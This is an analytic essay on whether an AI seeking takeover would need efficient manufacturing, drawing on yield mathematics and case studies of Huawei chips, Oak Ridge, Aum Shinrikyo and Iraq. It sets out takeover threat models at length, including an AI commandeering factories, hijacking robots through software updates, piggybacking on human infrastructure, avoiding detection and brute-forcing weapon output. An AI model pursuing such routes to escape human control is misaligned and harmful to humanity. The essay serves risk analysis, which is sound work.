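# Whether an AI seeking power would need efficient, high-yield production

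## The objection from production and the reply to it

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not humans survive. Most of the debate is about what AI systems would aim for and whether their makers could correct them, but a narrower dispute is about manufacturing. Controlling the physical world requires weapons, robots, power stations, computer chips and other goods that someone has to make. Sceptics think this would be an early obstacle for an AI seeking power, because mass production takes a long time to learn and thinking alone cannot build a factory. Their opponents have proposed several quite different ways an AI could get around the problem.

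How much production an AI would need to take over depends on what counts as a takeover, and writers differ on this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it, though people might stay alive and even prosper. Permanent disempowerment counts as a takeover if AI systems are in control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" for a harsher outcome in which humans are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. An AI could take over if it had what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a military or economic lead large enough that no rival or coalition can effectively resist. A takeover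 might also happen without such a lead if people had handed the running of armies and economies to AI systems and could no longer take it back.

### Four links

The objection rests on four claims. An AI would need physical power to take over. To get that power, it would need goods in large quantities, since one armed drone would make no difference but a hundred thousand might. To produce those quantities, it would need good yields, because a production line that ruins most of what it starts will not make enough. And it could get good yields only by running the line for months or years, finding and fixing what goes wrong. If all four claims are true, a sudden jump in machine intelligence would not bring a sudden jump in power, and people would have time to notice and act.

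Suppose a pottery opens a new line for mugs. On the first day the workers start 1,000 mugs, and 400 come out of the kiln without defects. The yield, meaning the share of units started that come out working, is 40 per cent. Over the next six months the workers slow the drying and change the glaze, until the line produces the 900 good mugs per 1,000 that the owner had planned on. This period, in which a new line goes from its first working unit to its planned volume and yield, is called the production ramp. The workers put some of what they learned in the manual, but not all of it. For example, the woman who loads the kiln puts the thicker mugs at the back left, where it is hotter, but she has never told anyone, so the yield drops when she is ill. Know-how that workers have but nobody has written down is called tacit process knowledge.

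A cleverer potter would guess better at the cause of a crack and might need ten firings where the others needed fifty, but each firing would take just as long. The last link of the chain rests on this, and sceptics usually press it with the example of computer chips, where the equivalent of a firing takes a very long time. Defects in a chip factory can have several causes at once, from contamination to drifting equipment. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, even an AI capable of perfect analysis would have to wait for real wafers to pass through thousands of process steps before it had anything to analyse. The post suggests, only as a hypothesis, that human-level AI with humanoid robots would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by just 20 to 30 per cent over two or three years. *The Closing Window* (2026), which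 concerns governments' ability to restrain AI, also places chip making among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and adds that new processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Chips are an extreme case, though. What is true of chips is true of drones or rifles only to the extent that making them resembles making chips, and the production of many useful goods has little in common with chipmaking.

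Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is the best-known journalist in this group to defend the objection. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he accepts that machines may well surpass human intelligence, but argues that the weakest step in the book's argument is the move from intelligence to power over the physical world. He thinks some systems, such as living organisms and wars, are too complex for anyone to predict without experiments, which are slow. His historical example is the atomic bomb. The physicists' insight was of no use until the American government mobilized vast resources to enrich uranium, and the government came out of the war with the power. The example supports the claim that insight needs industry behind it, but it is weaker evidence about who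 must own the industry, because the physicists were not trying to take it over.

### The difficulty of new weapons

The most detailed form of the objection is about weapons that do not exist yet. A critic inside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which many of the best-known takeover scenarios first circulated, raised it in response to three of those scenarios. In Yudkowsky's, a superintelligent AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and gets an unwitting person to combine them, producing a microscopic factory that builds lethal self-copying machines. In the scenario from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI development, AI scientists achieve decades of innovation in months. In Karnofsky's, AI systems find property where nobody can shut them down, develop advanced weapons there and set up robots to manufacture military equipment.

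The critic holds that all three leave out the steps between a design and a working weapon. Developing a new technology takes precision manufacturing facilities, particular raw materials, repeated building and testing, experimental data, and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work, all of which take time to put in place. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars, and a chip takes years to go from design to manufacture. By that standard, even a very capable AI should need years to design and build a working nanofactory, and longer to do it in secret, since the equipment, materials and skilled people would be easy to notice. A handful of people hired over the internet could not build one in a few months, even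 with such an AI instructing them.

The critic adds that nobody today knows how to design an artificial bacterium that would kill most of humanity. Finding out would take years of laboratory work, followed by tests on living organisms, including humans. An AI indifferent to safety could skip some of the years of trials that new drugs go through, but it would still have reason to test whether its weapon would work the first time it was used. Simulation could replace only some of this work because data and computing power are limited, so slow experiments in glassware and animals would still be needed. The critic concludes that better intelligence and planning would help, but that construction, transport, experiment and learning by doing would still take considerable time.

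This is a good argument against the scenarios as written, but its military examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. Stealth fighters and nuclear-powered carriers are among the most complicated things a military buys. The F-35's fifteen years also include design and testing, so they do not show how long it would take to ramp up production of a weapon whose design is already settled.

One reader replied to the critic that the time humans take to develop a technology is poor evidence of how long a much more capable designer would take. People who play video games for speed records finish far sooner than good ordinary players, even without exploiting bugs, and engineers build a familiar thing much faster than the first of its kind. The reader argued that greater intelligence can reduce the need for experiments, and that the AI would need only one technology, out of all those that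 could give it a huge lead, for which intelligence could replace most of the experiments. The reader named no manufacturing process where that has happened. The reply does cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but AlphaFold was trained on thousands of shapes that laboratories had already worked out. The reader guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of nanomachines would take between a day and five years, while the critic guessed perhaps three to ten years. The ranges overlap, and the main disagreement is about how short the time could be.

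The same reader thought a military takeover unlikely anyway, because an AI would have easier and safer methods. This matters more than the dispute over nanomachines, because the critic's objection is about new weapons. Even if the objection is right in every detail, most of it doesn't apply to an AI that never has to invent one.

### Where the replies break the chain

One can deny the argument's first step, that takeover needs new goods. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, describes a loss of control through small and apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money, until people cannot switch the AI systems off without losing their livelihoods. Factories go on making the same goods throughout. However, this route is slow and relies on people to build AI into everything first, so it does not support a scenario in which AI attacks suddenly.

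Another objection grants that power requires goods in large quantities but holds that those goods already exist in stockpiles. A stockpile here means any existing supply of weapons, robots, chips or materials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who calls the world's existing machines "dry powder" under the control of devices that are easy to reprogram. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from embodying an adversary. Their count combines mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. It measures how many machines an attacker might try to reach, not what those machines could do in a fight. They also argue that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risk.

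An AI may not need the months or years on the line described in the last step of the argument if it commandeers a factory where people have already put in that time. A commandeered factory is an existing plant that an AI has made to serve it by force, deception, purchase or control of its software. The kiln loader keeps working at her kiln and does not know whom the mugs are for. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it has something better. Karnofsky includes robots that unwitting or allied humans build with back doors in them. The researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*), describes humans building the robot industry and the automated military themselves, unaware that hostile AI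 systems already control their computers. The critic of new weapons anticipated part of this and doubted that an AI could manage large numbers of people. The critic argued that it would depend on a human front man, that governments could freeze its money, and that they could blockade any territory it held.

The remaining link in the objection is between quantity and yield, and the reply is that crude output is enough. Brute-force production means getting the needed output from a poor process by using more material, energy, labour or plant. If the pottery's yield never gets past 40 per cent, it can still ship 900 mugs by starting 2,250, provided that it has the clay and the kiln space. Lee himself concedes in his debate with Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*) that very many cheap robots with bad hands could do most tasks. But the robots he has in mind are clumsy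 and dependable. Extra material can make up for a line that scraps half its output, but not for one that ships robots liable to fail in the field.

### What the production would be for

Each of these replies is more convincing for some purposes than for others. An AI could use production to seize power, keep itself running, outgrow its rivals, or defeat an opponent who fights back. Whether a purpose requires production and whether it requires *efficient* production are separate questions, but people on both sides often answer one and treat the other as settled.

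Seizing power may need no production if existing stockpiles or people's dependence on the AI are enough. Where it does need some, the amount varies enormously with the plan. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND considered two ways an AI might cause extinction. The first would use the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, which already exist, though he judged that firing all of them would probably leave survivors. The second would make the planet uninhabitable with powerful greenhouse gases, which would take a few hundred megatons of chemicals. Even then, a chemical plant could presumably waste much of its feedstock and still make enough, and the hard part would be escaping notice. A takeover that leaves people alive should need less than extinction would.

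His list of what an AI would need for extinction also includes the ability to carry on without human support, which serves a different purpose. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* notes that humans run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone today would also kill itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records a similar argument that such an AI would die out along with civilization and some humans would outlive it. AI systems are self-sufficient if they can maintain and replace their hardware and power supply without human workers. This eventually requires production, because chips and transformers wear out, but the production need not be efficient. A wasteful industry would keep the AI going if it replaced machines as fast as they failed, and the AI needs no industry of its own while human workers keep running the existing one.

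Production matters more if an AI seeks power by outgrowing its rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that extracts materials, makes its own parts, assembles robots and builds further factories, and so keeps doubling without waiting for human labour. Scrap slows this growth because it uses up material and machine time that could have gone into building more machines. It need not stop the growth, though, and the outcome depends on how fast the AI's industry grows relative to its rivals'.

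When an opponent fights back, the AI no longer controls how long it has to produce what it needs. Weapons get used up or destroyed, the opponent is producing too, and goods that would have been enough next year are useless if the war ends this spring. Understanding AI stresses that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and that the defenders could call on other AI systems for help. If that is right, the AI would need a large and dependable output quickly despite starting with less, so this is the case where takeover depends most on the slow process of learning to run a production line well. Even so, if the AI had a stockpile big enough to win before the opponent could rearm, the difference in factories would not have time to affect the outcome.

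## What a low yield costs

Suppose the pottery spends £2 on clay, glaze, fuel and wages for every mug it starts. A mug that cracks costs as much as one that doesn't, so the good mugs have to carry the cost of the bad ones:

cost per good unit = cost per unit started / yield

Halving the yield from 80 to 40 per cent only doubles the cost of a good mug, from £2.50 to £5. A pottery selling to the public might go out of business at that cost, but a government at war would pay it, and so would an AI that cared about getting the goods and had the money.

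That holds only while there is spare kiln space. If the kilns are already full, a fall in yield from 80 to 40 per cent halves output until someone builds more kilns. The yield in the example also falls only to 40 per cent, but in some processes slightly worse performance at each stage reduces the yield to almost nothing.

### When failures multiply

If a unit can fail at any step and the failures are independent, the total yield is the product of the step yields, or p to the power n for n steps that each succeed with probability p. Over 500 steps, about 61 per cent of units come out good if each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, but about 0.7 per cent do if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Spoiling one piece in a hundred would be good work in most trades, but a factory that does so at every step has to start about 92 times as many units as the better factory to get the same output.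 If each unit started costs £2, a good unit costs about £3.30 in the better factory and about £304 in the worse one.

Inspecting units during production reduces the penalty, because a factory that spots a ruined unit at step 20 can skip the remaining 480. Suppose every step costs the same and inspectors catch every failure at once. The worse factory then needs about 15,000 steps for each good unit, compared with 76,000 if inspectors checked only at the end. The better factory, with the same inspectors, needs about 650. Inspection thus cuts the gap in steps per good unit from 92 times to 23 times, which is still too much for most buyers.

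The production ramp matters a great deal in long processes. Removing nine in ten of the failures at each step raises the worse factory's yield from 0.7 per cent to 61 per cent. No realistic increase in raw material would increase output as much, so the sceptics' argument about slow learning is strongest for these processes.

Computer chips have the same problem with area as well as with steps. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a round slice of silicon, the wafer, and cuts it into separate pieces called dies. One speck of dust in the wrong place can kill a die. If fatal defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A catches A × D of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

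yield = exp(−A × D)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A die of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest that current machines can print, yields about 45 per cent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 2 per cent at 0.5. A die of 1 square centimetre yields 90 per cent and 61 per cent. So when the process gets five times dirtier, the maker of small dies has to start half as many again, while the maker of large dies has to start about 25 times as many.

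The formula is a simplification. Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and others have none, and large dies usually do somewhat better than the formula predicts. Dies can also fail without dust, for example by running too slowly. But the general pattern holds, and it explains most of the methods manufacturers use to cope with a poor process.

### Ways around the defects

The most obvious way to reduce this waste is to make smaller parts and join them. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a factory uses about 437 square centimetres of silicon for every good 8-square-centimetre die. If it makes eight dies of 1 square centimetre instead, it uses about 13 square centimetres for a good set, plus whatever it loses in joining them. This saving depends on testing the small dies before joining them. Each has a 61 per cent chance of being good, so if the factory joins them untested,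 the chance that all eight are good is 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2 per cent, the same as for the single large die.

A designer can also put spare circuits on the part. If the large die is divided into eight equal blocks and the product needs only seven, the yield rises from 45 to 83 per cent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only from 2 to 11 per cent at 0.5. With 32 smaller blocks, of which the product needs 28, the spare area is still an eighth of the total, but the yield at 0.5 rises to about 68 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because some wiring serves every block and has no spare. Even without planned spares, a manufacturer may be able to sell a partly faulty die as a slower or lower-powered product.

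Rework means repairing a failed unit or repeating the step that failed. If workers catch and fix nine failures in ten, a step that succeeds 99 per cent of the time becomes a 99.9 per cent step, and the 500-step factory's yield returns to 61 per cent. A chip factory can wash off a misprinted layer of light-sensitive coating and print it again, but it cannot fix the mistake once it has etched the pattern into the wafer. In some other processes, a failed pass does the material no harm. Much of the uranium in the separation plants of the Second World War, for example, could go through again.

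The designer can also choose a simpler product. A product made in 50 steps, each with a 99 per cent yield, has an overall yield of 61 per cent, the same as one made in 500 steps at 99.9 per cent each. A cruder product can therefore be made in a factory with a much higher failure rate at each step, which is a large part of why evidence from chips applies so poorly to rifles or simple drones.

### Finding the bad units

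Each of these methods works only if someone knows which units are bad. So does the cost formula, which applies only if the pottery throws the cracked mugs away. Suppose a test catches nine bad mugs in ten and never rejects a good one. From 1,000 mugs at a yield of 90 per cent, the pottery ships 900 good mugs and 10 bad ones. At 40 per cent it ships 400 good and 60 bad, so about one customer in eight gets a mug that leaks. The test misses the same fraction of bad mugs, but there are six times as many bad mugs to catch. A producer with a poor process therefore needs better testing than one with a good process.

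Some goods cannot be fully tested without using them up. Firing a sample of shells shows roughly what share of the batch is bad, but not which of the remaining shells are. Buying more shells makes up for the duds only if a dud does no harm beyond failing to go off. Chips are among the easiest goods to sort, because a factory can test every die electrically without damaging it. So although chips are about the hardest thing to make with a good yield, a rich and determined buyer might be able to get enough working ones from a bad process, as China is currently trying to do.

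### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs the Ascend line of processors for training and running AI models. Their main manufacturer in China is SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so it uses older machines and builds up its finest layers in several passes. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. They found that its transistors were packed slightly more densely than on a comparable process at TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. To reach that density, SMIC had to use quadruple patterning on the tightest wiring layer, where the TSMC process needed only double patterning, so SMIC has more steps that can go wrong and less room for error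 in each.

All the public yield figures are estimates by outsiders or reports from unnamed sources, not on-the-record figures from Huawei or SMIC. In 2024 the research firm TrendForce put the yield of the Ascend 910B at 20 per cent, according to Asia Financial's *Four of five Huawei AI chips defective as US sanctions bite*. The 910C joins two 910B dies in one package. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, relay a Financial Times report from early 2025 that its yield was nearly 40 per cent, with a target of 60. A few months later an analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated around 30 per cent, as reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The yield may not have fallen, because the estimates are rough and the reports don't always make clear whether the figures are for dies or finished chips.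 Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives a yield of about one in five for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

According to the Financial Times report, the Ascend line first became profitable at a yield of 40 per cent. If that is right, a factory can throw away most of what it makes and still earn money, provided that its customers have few other suppliers.

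A 910C can fail at more than one stage of production. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites the Washington think tank CSIS, whose industry sources said that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, the stage that joins the chip's two dies. If Mizuho's 30 per cent refers to single dies, SMIC has to start about nine dies for each working 910C if Huawei tests them before pairing them, and about thirty if it doesn't.

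Huawei also appears to have made its dies smaller. The research organization Epoch AI reports that the 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. Epoch thinks yield is the likely reason. To show the effect of size, it assumes that a 137-square-millimetre phone chip yields 70 per cent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the older Ascend die would yield about 18 per cent and the newer one about 35 per cent. Because the 70 per cent is assumed, the doubling is more informative than either figure.

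In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged that low yields on large dies would rule out SMIC's N+3 process for data-centre chips. In May, the same firm's *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) held that smaller dies with advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields and large volumes. The two judgements are compatible if the first applies only to large dies. Huawei has taken the smaller-die approach, judging by Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, which reports that SMIC is making the 950PR, the main version of Huawei's 950 chip, on N+3, with a target of about 750,000 units in 2026.

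### How much of the output was home-made

The volume estimates look like a success for brute force. Epoch's outside estimate is 800,000 Ascend units in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put 2025 at 805,000, and Mizuho forecast 700,000. For 2026, unnamed sources in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* described a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock. At two dies per chip, that would make only about 800,000 accelerators, roughly half of Epoch's estimate, a difference that is easy to miss if dies are compared directly with chips.

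However, much of this output did not depend on SMIC's yield. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 units in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and that 653,000 of the 2025 units were two-die 910Cs. Those shipments needed roughly two million dies over the two years, not counting losses in packaging, so the TSMC stock alone could in principle have covered them. SMIC was also making dies, and the split is not public, but sales in 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence of what a factory can achieve at a yield of 30 or 40 per cent.

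The memory came from abroad too. An AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign stacks that reached China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of new controls and their enforcement. They expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected Huawei to finish far fewer chips because it would run short of memory. On their account, the memory shortage limited production that year rather than low yield, since SMIC could make up for bad dies by starting more wafers.

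Huawei avoided some of the shortage with a simpler design. Half of the 1.5 million units in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs, which probably use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory and suit only part of the work of running a model. Another 510,000 or so rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year. The remaining 240,000 or so use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

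Spare factory capacity is scarce as well. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in its latest quarter and could not meet demand. The figure covers the whole company, including its older and easier lines, so it doesn't measure the spare capacity for Ascend chips. Still, a factory that full can start more Ascend wafers only by expanding or turning other customers away. The price of a 910C board has risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, according to TrendForce. Buyers are willing to pay for the chips lost to low yield, but they still can't get all the chips they want.

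### More chips in place of better ones

Huawei also responds to its weak process by using more chips at once. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while the standard system from Nvidia, the American market leader, connects 72 chips in one rack. TechNode gives the 910C a peak speed of 800 trillion operations a second, so on paper the machine equals about 310 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claims that such systems match the computing capacity of those built from advanced Nvidia chips, and that customers have installed more than 1,000 of the 910C version.

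Using more chips takes more power and makes the system less reliable. Linking thousands of them requires more switches and optical parts, which draw electricity and break down more often, and data moving between distant chips can get held up in shared parts of the network. The teardown of the Huawei phone chip gives some idea of the power penalty. Its fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores did 20 per cent more work on 1 watt, though part of that gap is due to Apple's better designs rather than SMIC's process. Software is also a problem. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for that model, though it now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre, The Straits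 Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports. Epoch thinks good engineering could narrow the gap in practice, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that the gap closes.

Across the whole industry, chip quantity has not made up for lower quality. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's output. On those figures, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but get less than 4 per cent of the computing power. If it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Output on this scale may be plenty for a buyer who needs a few hundred thousand working accelerators and is willing to pay for the electricity, but it is far too little for one who has to outproduce Nvidia.

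## Brute-force production in practice

Huawei can use a poor process partly because its customers have few other suppliers. Producers who want the goods for their own use have sometimes tolerated far more waste. During the Second World War, the United States built a plant employing over 20,000 people to make a few dozen kilograms of uranium. Iraq revived the method in the 1980s but had made almost nothing with it when the Gulf War began. At about the same time, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it hoped was poisonous, but the liquid is not known to have harmed anyone.

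### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Almost all natural uranium is uranium-238. The Hiroshima bomb needed uranium-235, which is lighter, much rarer, and hard to separate from uranium-238 because the two are almost identical chemically. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, meaning it raised the share of uranium-235, by sending streams of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter atoms slightly more.

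The plant was enormous for what it produced. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant* describes nine main process buildings, about 200 others and nearly 80 acres of floor space, with almost 22,000 operating staff at the peak in August 1945. It gives a total cost of almost $573 million, though the items it lists add up to $560 million.

Y-12 was also unreliable. In May 1942 Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist behind the method, said that a plant making 100 grams a day could deliver its first product in a year if work started at once. Construction began in February 1943. The separators were arranged in large groups that the staff called "racetracks". Electrical and oil problems shut down the first, and the second was a "maintenance nightmare", according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. By the end of February 1944 the second had made about 200 grams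 of uranium at 12 per cent uranium-235, far short of what a bomb needed. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. The Department of Energy says that operational problems still plagued the plant that summer. By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme that included Y-12, was spending $100 million a month.

*Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) uses declassified records to calculate how much enriched uranium Y-12 shipped and when. In October 1944 it shipped a little over 50 grams a day. At that rate, the 64 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken more than three years. By early summer 1945 the rate was about 340 grams a day, and total shipments reached 64.3 kilograms on 17 July, three weeks before the bombing. So even with government funding, the plant had to increase its output to supply the bomb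 in time. Some of the increase came from better maintenance and chemistry at Y-12, and some from partly enriched uranium that two other Oak Ridge plants, using different methods, had begun sending it.

*Kilowatts to Kilotons*, by the physicist Reed, reports that Y-12 had used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity by the end of that July, about 100 times the energy that the bomb released. That is about 25 million kilowatt-hours for each kilogram shipped, not counting power used at the other plants. The bomb then wasted nearly all of the uranium. The Nuclear Museum estimates that about 1.38 per cent of it, less than 900 grams, fissioned, meaning that the atoms split and released energy. This still produced an explosion equal to 15,000 tons of TNT.

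The waste was tolerable because the United States needed so few bombs. The government was willing to spend nearly the whole $303 million construction cost to get enough uranium for the first one. It also paid for rival methods at the same time, without knowing which would work. Y-12 would have looked much worse if the government had needed more bombs. Wellerstein estimates that there was not enough uranium for a second bomb of the same type until mid-September, and that a programme using only such bombs could have dropped one about every two months. Output kept rising, and by the end of 1946 the plant had shipped enough uranium for 17 bombs, at an average of about $33 million each. But by then gaseous diffusion, one of the rival methods, had proved more efficient, and the government had dismantled all but two of Y-12's racetracks.

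An AI that needed only one or two extremely powerful objects could tolerate the same kind of waste if it had a government's money. But few goods are so powerful that one or two would be enough. A single drone or robot does very little, so a plant that took two years to make its first one would be useless.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin, it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It owned about two dozen properties and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Bleek calls the programme the most extensive of its kind uncovered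 outside a state.

Much of what Bleek reports comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, whose team interviewed cult members, including some on death row. (Bleek worked on its early stages.) The team estimated from these interviews that the cult had produced about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects. One member reportedly slipped into a tank and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill. The cult sprayed the liquid from trucks anyway, at targets that included the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 it made another 10 to 20 tonnes of material, meant to cause anthrax. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets may have died, but no people are known to have been harmed.

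The cult had planned to kill large numbers of people but apparently produced no working biological weapons. Brute force can't solve that problem, because making more attempts doesn't help when the yield is zero.

Accounts differ on why the cult had no usable yield. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* says that the cult made large amounts of toxin but that its crude production methods left the toxin harmless. Bleek thinks it more likely that the cult never had suitable bacteria for either weapon. In that case, running the process longer or on a larger scale would not have helped.

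When he presented the study, Danzig stressed that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the biological programme had been trained on viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria, so despite his qualifications he did not have the tacit process knowledge the job needed.

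Haste and bad management also played a part, and Bleek gives the cult's bungling about as much weight as the difficulty of the task. The leader ordered the toxin after an election defeat in 1990, and members were spraying it within months, even though they had seen that the mice were healthy. In 1993 they again started mass production without evidence that their material could cause disease. The cult had no real production ramp, because it did not act on the bad test results it had.

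A more capable planner would have stopped after the mice and set a slower timetable, and it might have seen that the programme lacked people with the right experience. But it would still have had to find or train them. Bleek thinks that several further obstacles would probably have defeated the cult even if it had overcome the first, so with better management its leaders might only have learned sooner how much they could not do.

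The same leaders ran the cult's chemical programme, so it provides a rough test of these explanations. The cult made enough sarin to kill and injure people on several occasions, though its attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents failed. If bad management were the whole explanation, the chemical work should have failed as completely as the biological work. This supports Danzig's view that know-how also made a difference. It also suggests that good instructions from an AI would help inexperienced people much more with some kinds of production than with others.

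Fear of discovery added to the cult's problems. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, apparently because investigators could have traced an order back to it, and this may be why it ended up with unsuitable ones. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not return to biological weapons until 1992.

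### Iraq's separators

Iraq turned to uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The following year it began exploring electromagnetic separation, starting from unclassified Manhattan Project data, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay, who both served on inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They write that the method suited Iraq because it had cheap electricity and hydroelectric plants that stood idle much of the time. Iraq also considered gaseous diffusion, the more efficient method that had replaced Y-12, but rejected it partly because it expected the purchases to attract attention.

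The main plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had room for 70 first-stage separators. If they had all worked as designed, they could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only eight were running when the war began. By Iraq's own account, the plant had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent uranium-235, which is too low for a bomb.

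Those 600 grams contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, about as much as the 200 grams that Y-12's second racetrack had made by the end of February 1944. Oak Ridge shipped its first bomb's worth 17 months later, so the estimate in the summary of Davis and Kay's article, that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb, looks plausible. But Oak Ridge had far more equipment. Each of its first-stage racetracks contained 96 separating tanks, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks*, whereas Iraq had been installing about one separator a month. At that pace, installing the other 62 separators would have taken more than five years, although 17 of them were already in assembly. In one of the eight installed separators, the main components were available only 15 to 25 per cent of the time, when the design called for 55. Davis and Kay say they do not know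 whether Iraq could have got the full set working. The war stopped the build-up near its beginning, so the tiny output is weak evidence about what the plant could eventually have produced.

The programme had gone undetected for years because foreign experts did not expect anyone to use such an inefficient method. American analysts had discounted the method as too slow and were looking for centrifuges, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). (Iraq was working on centrifuges too.) The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material twice a year but did not look for undeclared factories. Even during the war, military planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Then an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance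 showed hundreds of people removing equipment. That convinced the planners the site was important, and large air raids destroyed it.

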